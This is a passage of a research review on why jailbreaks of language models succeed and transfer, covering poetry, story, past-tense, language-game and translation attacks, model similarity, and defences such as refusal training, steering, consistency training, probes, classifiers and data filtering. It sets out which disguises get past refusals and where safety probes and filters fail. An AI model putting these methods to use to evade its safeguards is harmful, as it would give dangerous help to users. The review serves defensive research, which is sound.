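| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
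| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |

The paper says that verse weakened every model, but in its own results Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies less often to the poems (0.6%) than to the plain requests (2.3%). The rate for GPT-5 nano rose by less than a percentage point. The other 23 models had larger increases, up to 68 points for DeepSeek V3.1.

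The provider mattered more than the size of the model. Google's three models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the large Gemini 2.5 Pro, all gave unsafe replies to between 65% and 67% of the poems. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for 6%, and its two smaller versions for 4% and 1%. A provider's average can still hide differences between its models. OpenAI's small open-weight model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave unsafe replies to 23% of the poems.

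Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may sometimes refuse more because they can't work out the request behind a metaphor. The study's labels can't be used to test this, since a reply that misses the point counts as safe. But misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the gap between providers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the most capable models in the test, and they probably understood poems that Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout could follow. More likely, the two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests carried over better to verse, or filters around them caught some of the poems. The study used each provider's default safety settings, so filters may have affected the results.

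DeepSeek R1 wrote the poems and was one of the judges, which might have favoured attacks on DeepSeek's own models. This is less worrying because, in a smaller test with 20 poems written by people, DeepSeek's models still gave unsafe replies 85% to 95% of the time. Those 20 poems worked every time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 nano.

A model that resists attacks in one literary form may not resist them in another. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested the same 25 models and one more with 40 short stories. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to 47.5% of the stories, up from an average of 30% on the 20 human-written poems. The GPT-5 models had given unsafe replies to 10% or less of those poems, but the rates for OpenAI's models on the stories ranged from 35% to 57%. The Qwen and Llama models were the most vulnerable to the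 stories, with unsafe replies about 91% of the time.

The stories came with an analytical task, so competing objectives may explain part of their success. The two sets also covered different requests. Still, the differences between providers changed considerably from one set to the other, as one would expect if each provider's safety training covered some forms better than others.

### Similar models fall to the same attacks

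If two models share weaknesses because they process text in similar ways, a measure of their similarity should help predict whether attacks transfer between them. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. For each input, they scored ten replies from every model, using the average score to measure the input's strength and the highest to measure its success.

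They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations lay closest to it in a given model. Connecting each prompt to its 100 neighbours gives a network, G, and the similarity of models A and B is

similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The top of the fraction is the number of connections in both networks, and the bottom is the number in at least one. The similarity is 1 if the networks are identical. If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, it is 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

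Angell and colleagues measured transfer by testing how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used the AUC, the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a jailbreak that failed on the second. Averaged over both directions of transfer, the AUC was high for every pair of highly similar models. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, it rose fairly steadily with similarity.

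Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUC, so similarity doesn't seem necessary for transfer. A jailbreak may work on nearly any model, or both models' developers may have left out the same kinds of refusal example.

The AUC also measures whether two models have the same order of weaknesses, not how weak they are, so it can be high even when most jailbreaks fail to transfer. If 1,000 jailbreaks succeeded on one model and only the strongest 20 of those succeeded on another, the AUC would be close to 1 even though 98% failed to transfer.

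Angell and colleagues then tried to increase similarity directly through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the replies of a "teacher". They used three pairs of models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. They trained each student on its teacher's replies to harmless prompts only. To preserve the student's refusals, they also trained it on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests.

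Similarity rose by between 0.10 and 0.14 in each case. For the Gemma teacher and its Qwen student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student now also worked better on the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and the GCG suffixes that the researchers created on the student.

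These figures combine all 33 strategies, so they show that transfer depends on similarity in general, but they don't show whether translations or encodings transfer more easily than role play.

### Attacks in text and attacks on a model's internals

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, when two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text. They argue that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. A change to the input can transfer because every model receives the same text, while a change to a model's internal activations usually can't because other models arrange their activations differently.

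They prove this for a simple network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and combines them using weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute the same function with a rotated version of those numbers. If Q is the rotation, the second network's internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so the rotations cancel. Any change to x therefore changes both outputs equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

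If Q is random, the best such attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is about √(2 / (πH)) times as large on average. With H = 4,096 internal numbers, a common size for a small language model, that is about 1.2%. Half the time, the effect is in the wrong direction.

The part of the proof about text is true by construction, because the two networks give the same output for every input. Real models give different outputs, and the differences that matter here are in what they refuse. The proof explains why internal attacks fail to transfer, but not how often text attacks succeed.

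The experiments on language models fit this account. Gupta and colleagues trained "soft prompts", vectors fed directly into a model in place of those it computes from words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed ones, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single small Llama model fine-tuned on different datasets. The activations of those versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

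Some of those independent pairs were very similar by another measure, CKA, with scores up to 0.99. CKA compares the overall arrangement of activations. Like the measure that Angell and colleagues used, it ignores rotation, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Two models can represent the same prompts as similar to each other, which should help text attacks transfer, even when their activations share nothing that a soft prompt could exploit.

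Gupta and colleagues also created text suffixes on pairs of models that can read images, then tested them on 14 other models without images. A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one model and never on another. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model family, which is consistent with the results on similarity.

Attacks that use translation, tense changes or encoding alter the text of a request, so they avoid the obstacle that stops soft prompts from transferring between models. Whether they succeed depends on how the receiving model handles that text.

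### Shared gaps or a deeper flaw?

Angell and colleagues argue from their results that jailbreaks succeed because of "a deeper flaw in the representations computed by models", and not only because safety training fails to generalize. If they are right, the inputs that safety training leaves uncovered are only part of the problem.

However, similar models could also share gaps. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain examples, and the model's representations determine which other inputs it treats the same way. If two models represent a disguised request similarly, and both learned to refuse from similar plain requests, their refusals will tend to fail on the same disguises. On this view, representations help explain where a gap lies, so explaining transfer by similar representations is compatible with explaining it by shared gaps. Models in one family probably share much of their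 safety data, which would also make attacks transfer more often between similar models.

The distillation experiments are harder to explain this second way. The student learned none of the teacher's refusals, so shared refusal data can't account for the increase in transfer. But imitating the teacher could still have changed which forms the student understood and how far its own refusals extended, and both changes would move the student's gap closer to the teacher's.

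Distillation may also have made the student easier to jailbreak. Angell and colleagues included refusals in the training because fine-tuning can damage safety, but those refusals were of plain requests. If the student became more likely to comply with harmful requests in other forms, a different set of jailbreaks would count as strong, and that alone could change the transfer rate. Researchers could check this by training the student on an unrelated model's replies and seeing whether transfer to the original teacher rises as much. If it does, similarity to the teacher isn't the cause.

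There is some evidence for a mechanism that several models could share. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared the activations of harmful requests before and after three automated attacks. In three Llama models, successful attacks moved a request's activations further towards those of harmless prompts than failed attacks did. For GCG on Llama 2 7B, the original requests were 85 units from the centre of the harmless prompts, failed attacks were 73 and successful ones were 46. The pattern was less consistent in Gemma 7B, whose activations hardly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones even before the attacks.

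If many models place harmful and harmless requests at opposite ends of a similar scale, one rewording could move a request along that scale in all of them. But Lin and colleagues did not test transfer, and all three of their attacks were search-based. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a related explanation from research on image classifiers, that different models learn the same fragile features and a small change to an image can disrupt those features in every model that relies on them.

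The receiving model's safety training still matters. Claude v1.3 resisted a template that worked on both OpenAI models, and Meade and colleagues found large differences between methods of safety training. Similar representations may make the same attacks promising on two models, but a developer can train one of them to refuse.

An experiment could separate these influences by taking two base models with different pretraining and training two copies of each, one on refusal examples that include requests in verse and the other on refusal examples that include requests in several languages. If gaps depend mainly on which forms the refusal examples cover, attacks should transfer between models trained on the same examples, even if their pretraining differed. If gaps depend mainly on representations from pretraining, attacks should transfer between models with the same base. Open models with published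 training data make this test possible, although pretraining two models from scratch would be expensive.

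## Can developers close the gap?

Developers can usually close a training gap once they know about it, by adding refusals in the missing form to the training data. Xu and colleagues rank training-gap attacks as comparatively easy to fix, which is about right for known forms. But the added refusals tend to make the model refuse more harmless requests, and they often give little protection against forms missing from the data. Several newer methods are meant to cover those forms too, by training the model differently or putting another safeguard around it.

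### Adding the missing examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to close the past-tense gap by training a model to refuse harmful past-tense questions. They reworded 50 harmful requests into 394 such questions and paired each with a one-line refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other harmful requests. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed between runs. The last column gives the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

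| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples stopped the attack almost completely, but the model then refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. When almost a third of the training examples end in the same refusal sentence, the model can lower its training loss by making that sentence more likely after any prompt. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data counteracts this, because refusing is the wrong answer in them. Enough of these conversations kept over-refusal low, but they also made the training less effective against the attack.

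The trade-off may be less steep than the table suggests. Ordinary conversations seldom come close to a forbidden subject, so they teach the model little about how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmless past-tense questions about crime or weapons would probably teach it more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also expect better results with more data. Their 2% mix already did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and was jailbroken by the attack 27% of the time.

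With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also don't report testing harmless questions in the past tense, so a model that had started refusing history questions in general could still do well on their measure.

### Does a repair spread to other forms?

The repaired model refused new requests, but all of them were in the past tense. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the form too, using language games, which alter words by a simple rule. In Ubbi Dubbi, a children's game, speakers add "ub" before each vowel sound, so "pancake" becomes "pubancubake". The researchers used four existing games and eight they made up, and had people judge the replies. In Ubbi Dubbi, GPT-4o gave harmful content in response to 96% of the AdvBench requests.

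They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in specific games. The model learned to refuse in those games but still answered harmful requests in others, including close variants of the games it was trained on.

Even without fine-tuning, a small change to a game's rule could greatly affect how often an attack succeeded. Two of the invented games insert a marker before every other letter and differ only in the marker and in which letters get it. Qwen2.5 32B gave harmful content for 94% of the AdvBench requests in one of these games and 17% in the other. GPT-4o's rates were 80% and 78%. The 17% may partly reflect misunderstanding, because irrelevant replies counted as failed attacks. All the models in the study date from 2024.

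Kim and colleagues found something similar with unfinished sentences. Their training helped Llama 3.1 8B with only one of the three connecting phrases it covered, and the attack worked slightly better than before with several phrases outside the training. On Qwen3 4B, the same training raised the attack's success rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that training this model to refuse abruptly clashed with its tendency to reinterpret harmful requests in a safe way instead of refusing them.

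A model that resists a known jailbreak in one language may not resist it in another. Leading models now refuse plain harmful requests about equally well in many languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to 6% of plain requests in English and 4% in Chinese. With one published jailbreak added, the rate was 0% in English and 45% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rate with the same jailbreak was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. One explanation is that the developers had trained the models to refuse this jailbreak mainly in English. Training a model to refuse two forms of request separately may therefore not teach it to refuse them when they are combined.

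Steering defences show the same pattern. They leave the model's weights alone and push its activations towards refusal as it runs, when those activations look like those of a jailbreak. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing steering method, AlphaSteer, on some families of attack and tested it on others, using Mistral 7B. When AlphaSteer was trained on three families of automated attack, StrongREJECT scores were below 9% for those families and averaged about 30% for three unseen ones.

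That is still much better than the 56% that the unseen families scored without a defence, so some protection carried over. But training on more families hardly increased it. The score for PAIR was 38% after training on one other family, 37% after two and 36% after three. It fell to 8% only when the training included PAIR itself.

### Training on several attacks at once

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Liang and colleagues find the experts that are more active in successful jailbreaks than in refused versions of the same requests. They train only those experts to refuse, then train the router to route disguised requests more like plain ones.

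The experiment used three attacks: one that reverses the text of the request, one that wraps it in nested stories and one that rewords it persuasively. The table shows how often Qwen3 30B gave a harmless reply under each attack, depending on which attacks its training had included.

| Trained against | Reversed text | Nested stories | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
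| nothing | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Reversed text | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Nested stories | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
| all three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Training on all three attacks gave complete protection against them, and the protection held up on new requests. A smaller model, OLMoE, gave harmless replies to 87% to 99% of StrongREJECT's requests. All three strategies were in the training data, although the paper describes this result as generalization to strategies absent from it. Training on a single attack is a better test of protection against unseen ones, and it worked well in only one case, where training on reversed text also protected against nested stories.

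The training did leave out multi-turn conversations. On a fixed set of multi-turn attacks, the share of harmless replies reached 68% for OLMoE and 76% for Qwen. Against an attacker that adapts during the conversation, even an extended version of the method reached only 45% to 55%.

Liang and colleagues also found how a repair can look better than it is. When they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights instead of selected experts, the model gave harmless replies to at least 99% of requests under each attack. That rate fell to between 54% and 61% when they forced the fine-tuned model to use the original model's choice of experts. The fine-tuning had largely taught the router to avoid the unsafe experts, which remained in the model. An attack built to steer text back towards unrepaired experts succeeded 60% of the time against this model, compared with 12% against the model with selected experts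 repaired.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

If adding more known attacks helps little with unknown ones, a developer could try to generate the unknown ones. Chen and colleagues do this inside the model, without writing any prompts. They start with the activations of a plain harmful request that the model refuses, h, and add a vector:

h′ = h + R·v

Here v is a direction and R is a fixed distance. The search looks for directions that cause large, consistent changes in later layers, whatever those changes are. Many of these directions switch off refusal. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 148 of 512 directions made the model answer a given harmful request.

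The training alternates between two steps. The first finds directions that the current defence handles badly. The second adjusts the defence to push the corresponding activations back towards refusal while leaving the activations of harmless requests almost unchanged.

The finished defence was trained without real jailbreaks, but it scored between about 1% and 7% (lower is better) on each of six attack families in three models. On Mistral it averaged 5.3%, slightly better than the 5.9% for AlphaSteer when trained on all six attack families. GCG suffixes optimized against the defence itself raised its score from 7% to between 13% and 16%.

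The defence increased over-refusal. The three models originally refused 2% to 7% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 17% to 23% with the defence. The true increase may be larger, since the training used 500 questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy on maths and general knowledge fell by four points or less.

The six attack families don't include translation, ciphers or changes of tense. The simulation also starts with requests the model has recognized as harmful, so it should help in cases where the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. It may not help in a language such as Yoruba, where the harm signal seems to fade.

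### Training for the same response

Another approach, consistency training, trains the model to respond to a request the same way however the user words it, a property that Broomfield and colleagues use as a test of safety. The developer pairs a plain request, x, with a disguised version, x′. The model already refuses x, so its own behaviour on x can serve as the standard for x′.

The simplest version collects the model's refusals of plain requests and fine-tunes it to give the same replies to the disguised ones. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches the model to recognize the particular disguises in the training data. In their version, the model being trained, called the student, writes its own reply to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher,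 then rates each token of that reply as if it were answering the plain request. The training signal for token t is

δ = log P_student(token t | x′, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(token t | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives the opening word "Sure" a probability of 60% after the disguised request, and the teacher gives it 0.1% after the plain one. Then δ is log 600, or about 6.4, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the student gives "Sorry" 30% and the teacher gives it 90%, δ is about −1.1, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. The sum of these terms, averaged over the student's replies, is a KL divergence, which reaches zero when the disguise no longer makes any difference. Because the student keeps writing new replies, training corrects the mistakes the student currently makes.

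Han and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, with disguises written by PAIR. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On average, these attackers succeeded on 97% of new requests against the undefended models and about 1% or less after on-policy training.

It is unclear how much better this is than plain imitation, because the paper gives conflicting figures for imitation. The abstract says that imitation defended against 87% of requests, the introduction says that the attacker broke 87%, and the results section says that the attacker broke 5% on average. The results section's figures for two individual models, 12% and 4%, fit the 5%, so the advantage over imitation is probably a few percentage points of attack success.

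The two methods differed more in their side effects. Imitation reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single digits on three general benchmarks and also caused more over-refusal. On-policy training kept a substantial part of the accuracy, but it takes more computation because the student writes new replies at every step and the teacher scores them.

The disguises in this experiment were stories, role play and similar framings in prose. The defence held against new wordings of that kind, but Han and colleagues did not test translations or encodings. The method allows for both, since x and x′ can be any two versions of a request, but a developer would have to adapt it. The teacher is given an English request and would assign a very low probability to a Zulu reply, so training on Zulu versions would also push the model to answer in English.

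The two versions must also be equivalent. A question about the past often isn't equivalent to one about the present, so a model trained to treat them alike would be worse at answering questions about history.

### Training a model to reason about its rules

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its reasoning models, teaches a model the rules behind its refusals. The developers train the model on the content of their usage policies and have it reason about them before it answers. In principle this could close many gaps at once. For example, a model that decodes an encoded request in its reasoning then has the request in plain language, where its refusals are strongest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the separation between reasoning and answer also works like a built-in filter, since the model can still refuse after thinking through a reply.

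In the first results, the past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, hardly less often than on the two GPT-4o models. The future-tense version succeeded on 45% and 56%, respectively. The possible harm often appeared in the reasoning summaries, so the failure probably lay in how the models applied the safety policy, and being better at reading unusual phrasing would not have helped.

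The o1 models date from 2024. Later results are better but don't isolate the method's effect. GPT-5, which also reasons, gave unsafe replies to only 6% of the harmful requests in verse described earlier, though filters may have caught some of them. PAIR's disguises worked on 36% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, before Han and colleagues trained it further, so reasoning alone isn't enough. They had set the model to low reasoning effort, and more effort might have helped, but it would also make every reply more expensive, including replies to harmless questions.

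### Separate classifiers and probes

A developer can also leave the gap in the model and try to catch the harmful exchanges that result. A classifier is a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. This works well but takes a lot of compute, because a second language model has to process everything the first one reads or writes. A probe takes far less compute because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

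*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, combines the two. Its probe takes the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at each token, h, and computes a weighted sum. It then averages the result over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off:

score at token t = average of (w·h + b) over tokens t − 15 to t

A classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the probe's training data with probabilities of harm, known as soft labels. On its own, the probe resisted attacks nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

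In the full system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe with a classifier. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth of the computation needed to run its main classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% with the previous generation. Testers found about 5 serious weaknesses per million queries, compared with 19 for the earlier system. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, although AISI has since announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these figures don't measure how well the system works on other subjects.

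Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. If 100 of every million conversations are attacks, a detector that flags 5% of harmless conversations raises about 50,000 false alarms to catch at most 100 attacks. If it flags only 0.05%, it raises about 500.

Many research detectors are still tested at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It tracks how close a prompt stays to known harmless prompts across the model's layers. Disguised requests tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. At the 5% rate, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B.

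The researchers also used full knowledge of how the detectors work to attack them. An earlier method, which compares activations with a refusal direction, caught almost none of these attacks, while the new one still caught 85% on Vicuna 7B. Both models are old, and the test does not show how the detector would perform at the much lower false-alarm rates that a public service needs.

### Does a safeguard have to understand whatever the model understands?

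Wei and colleagues' principle of safety-capability parity suggests that a filter must be as capable as the model it protects. For example, a filter that can't process Zulu can't detect a harmful request in Zulu. AISI's observation about systems with weaker monitors also supports the principle.

But a filter that understands a form won't necessarily block harmful requests written in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the harmful requests in the present tense and 27% in the past tense. Filters able to judge the present-tense requests could surely understand the past-tense ones, so they seem to have had much the same training gap as the models behind them.

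In terms of the sets defined earlier, U contains the forms that the model understands and R those in which it refuses. If D contains the forms in which the detector works, what remains open is

U \ (R ∪ D)

A detector helps only if it catches requests that the model fails to refuse. If a model and its filter each miss 10% of disguised requests, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. Training both on similar examples brings a developer closer to the 10% case. Anthropic found that its probe and its separate classifier make partly different errors, which is why combining them worked better than using either alone.

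A probe still has to learn what to look for, even though it seems to satisfy parity automatically by reading the model's own representation of the text. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. The standard type, which averages its scores over the whole input, missed 99% of attacks hidden in long contexts. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score −1, for example, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −0.9 in one of 10,000.

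The researchers solved this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result, which does not depend on the text's length. The probe then missed only 3% of the long-context attacks, even though it had not been trained on any long texts. In that study, which dealt with cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. The fix worked on inputs absent from the training data, but the researchers knew about the problem and designed the probe around it.

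Developers can also protect a model with safeguards that can't read everything the model can. A safeguard that checks the answer doesn't need to read the request if the answer is in plain English. Attackers have responded by asking for coded answers, which Anthropic's earlier classifier could miss because it judged the answer separately from the request. The newer one reads the answer together with the request that explains the code. Developers can also block anything the safeguard can't read. This works for any code, known or not, but it also blocks harmless users of that code, or of a language the safeguard can't read.

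### Removing the knowledge

All of these methods leave the harmful knowledge in the model. If a developer removes that knowledge from the pretraining data, the form of the request should stop mattering. In terms of the three-factor formula, the model may still understand the request and agree to answer, but its answer is less likely to be correct in any language or code.

In 2026, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere compared two ways of filtering training data, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One method removed whole documents. The other removed individual tokens, so it also caught medical passages in documents about something else. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, the largest model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation after token filtering and about 30 times as much after document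 filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to related knowledge of biology.

The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, they refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered models did, and they behaved normally on other subjects. In this experiment, having less medical knowledge seems to have helped the models distinguish medical questions from others, although one might expect a model to need knowledge of a subject to recognize and refuse it.

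Medicine, however, is fairly easy to pick out. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon also belongs to ordinary biology, and a filter that removed it would make the model less useful to researchers. A larger model might also learn a filtered subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a document the user supplies. Filtering can't do much about harassment, fraud or propaganda, which take hardly any special knowledge. It also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer can't use it to fix a finished model.

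### Reaching forms that nobody listed

Developers can often close the gap for a known form of attack by training on a few hundred examples of it and enough harmless ones. For unknown forms, a probe backed by a classifier is currently the best tradeoff on a closed service. Because it judges the whole exchange, it can still catch an attack from a readable answer when the request is too strange to recognize, and the reported effect on ordinary users is small. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch such safeguards off. For these models, filtering the pretraining data protects best against new forms, but only for harms that depend on specialized knowledge.

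Among the methods that repair refusal itself, training on simulated jailbreaks has the strongest evidence of working against attacks not seen in training, but the trained model refuses roughly a fifth of borderline harmless questions. On-policy consistency training also looks promising, but its tests used disguises similar to those in training. A direct test of either method would leave entire kinds of disguise out of training, for example by training on role play and ciphers and testing on Zulu and the past tense, and would include harmless requests in each form.
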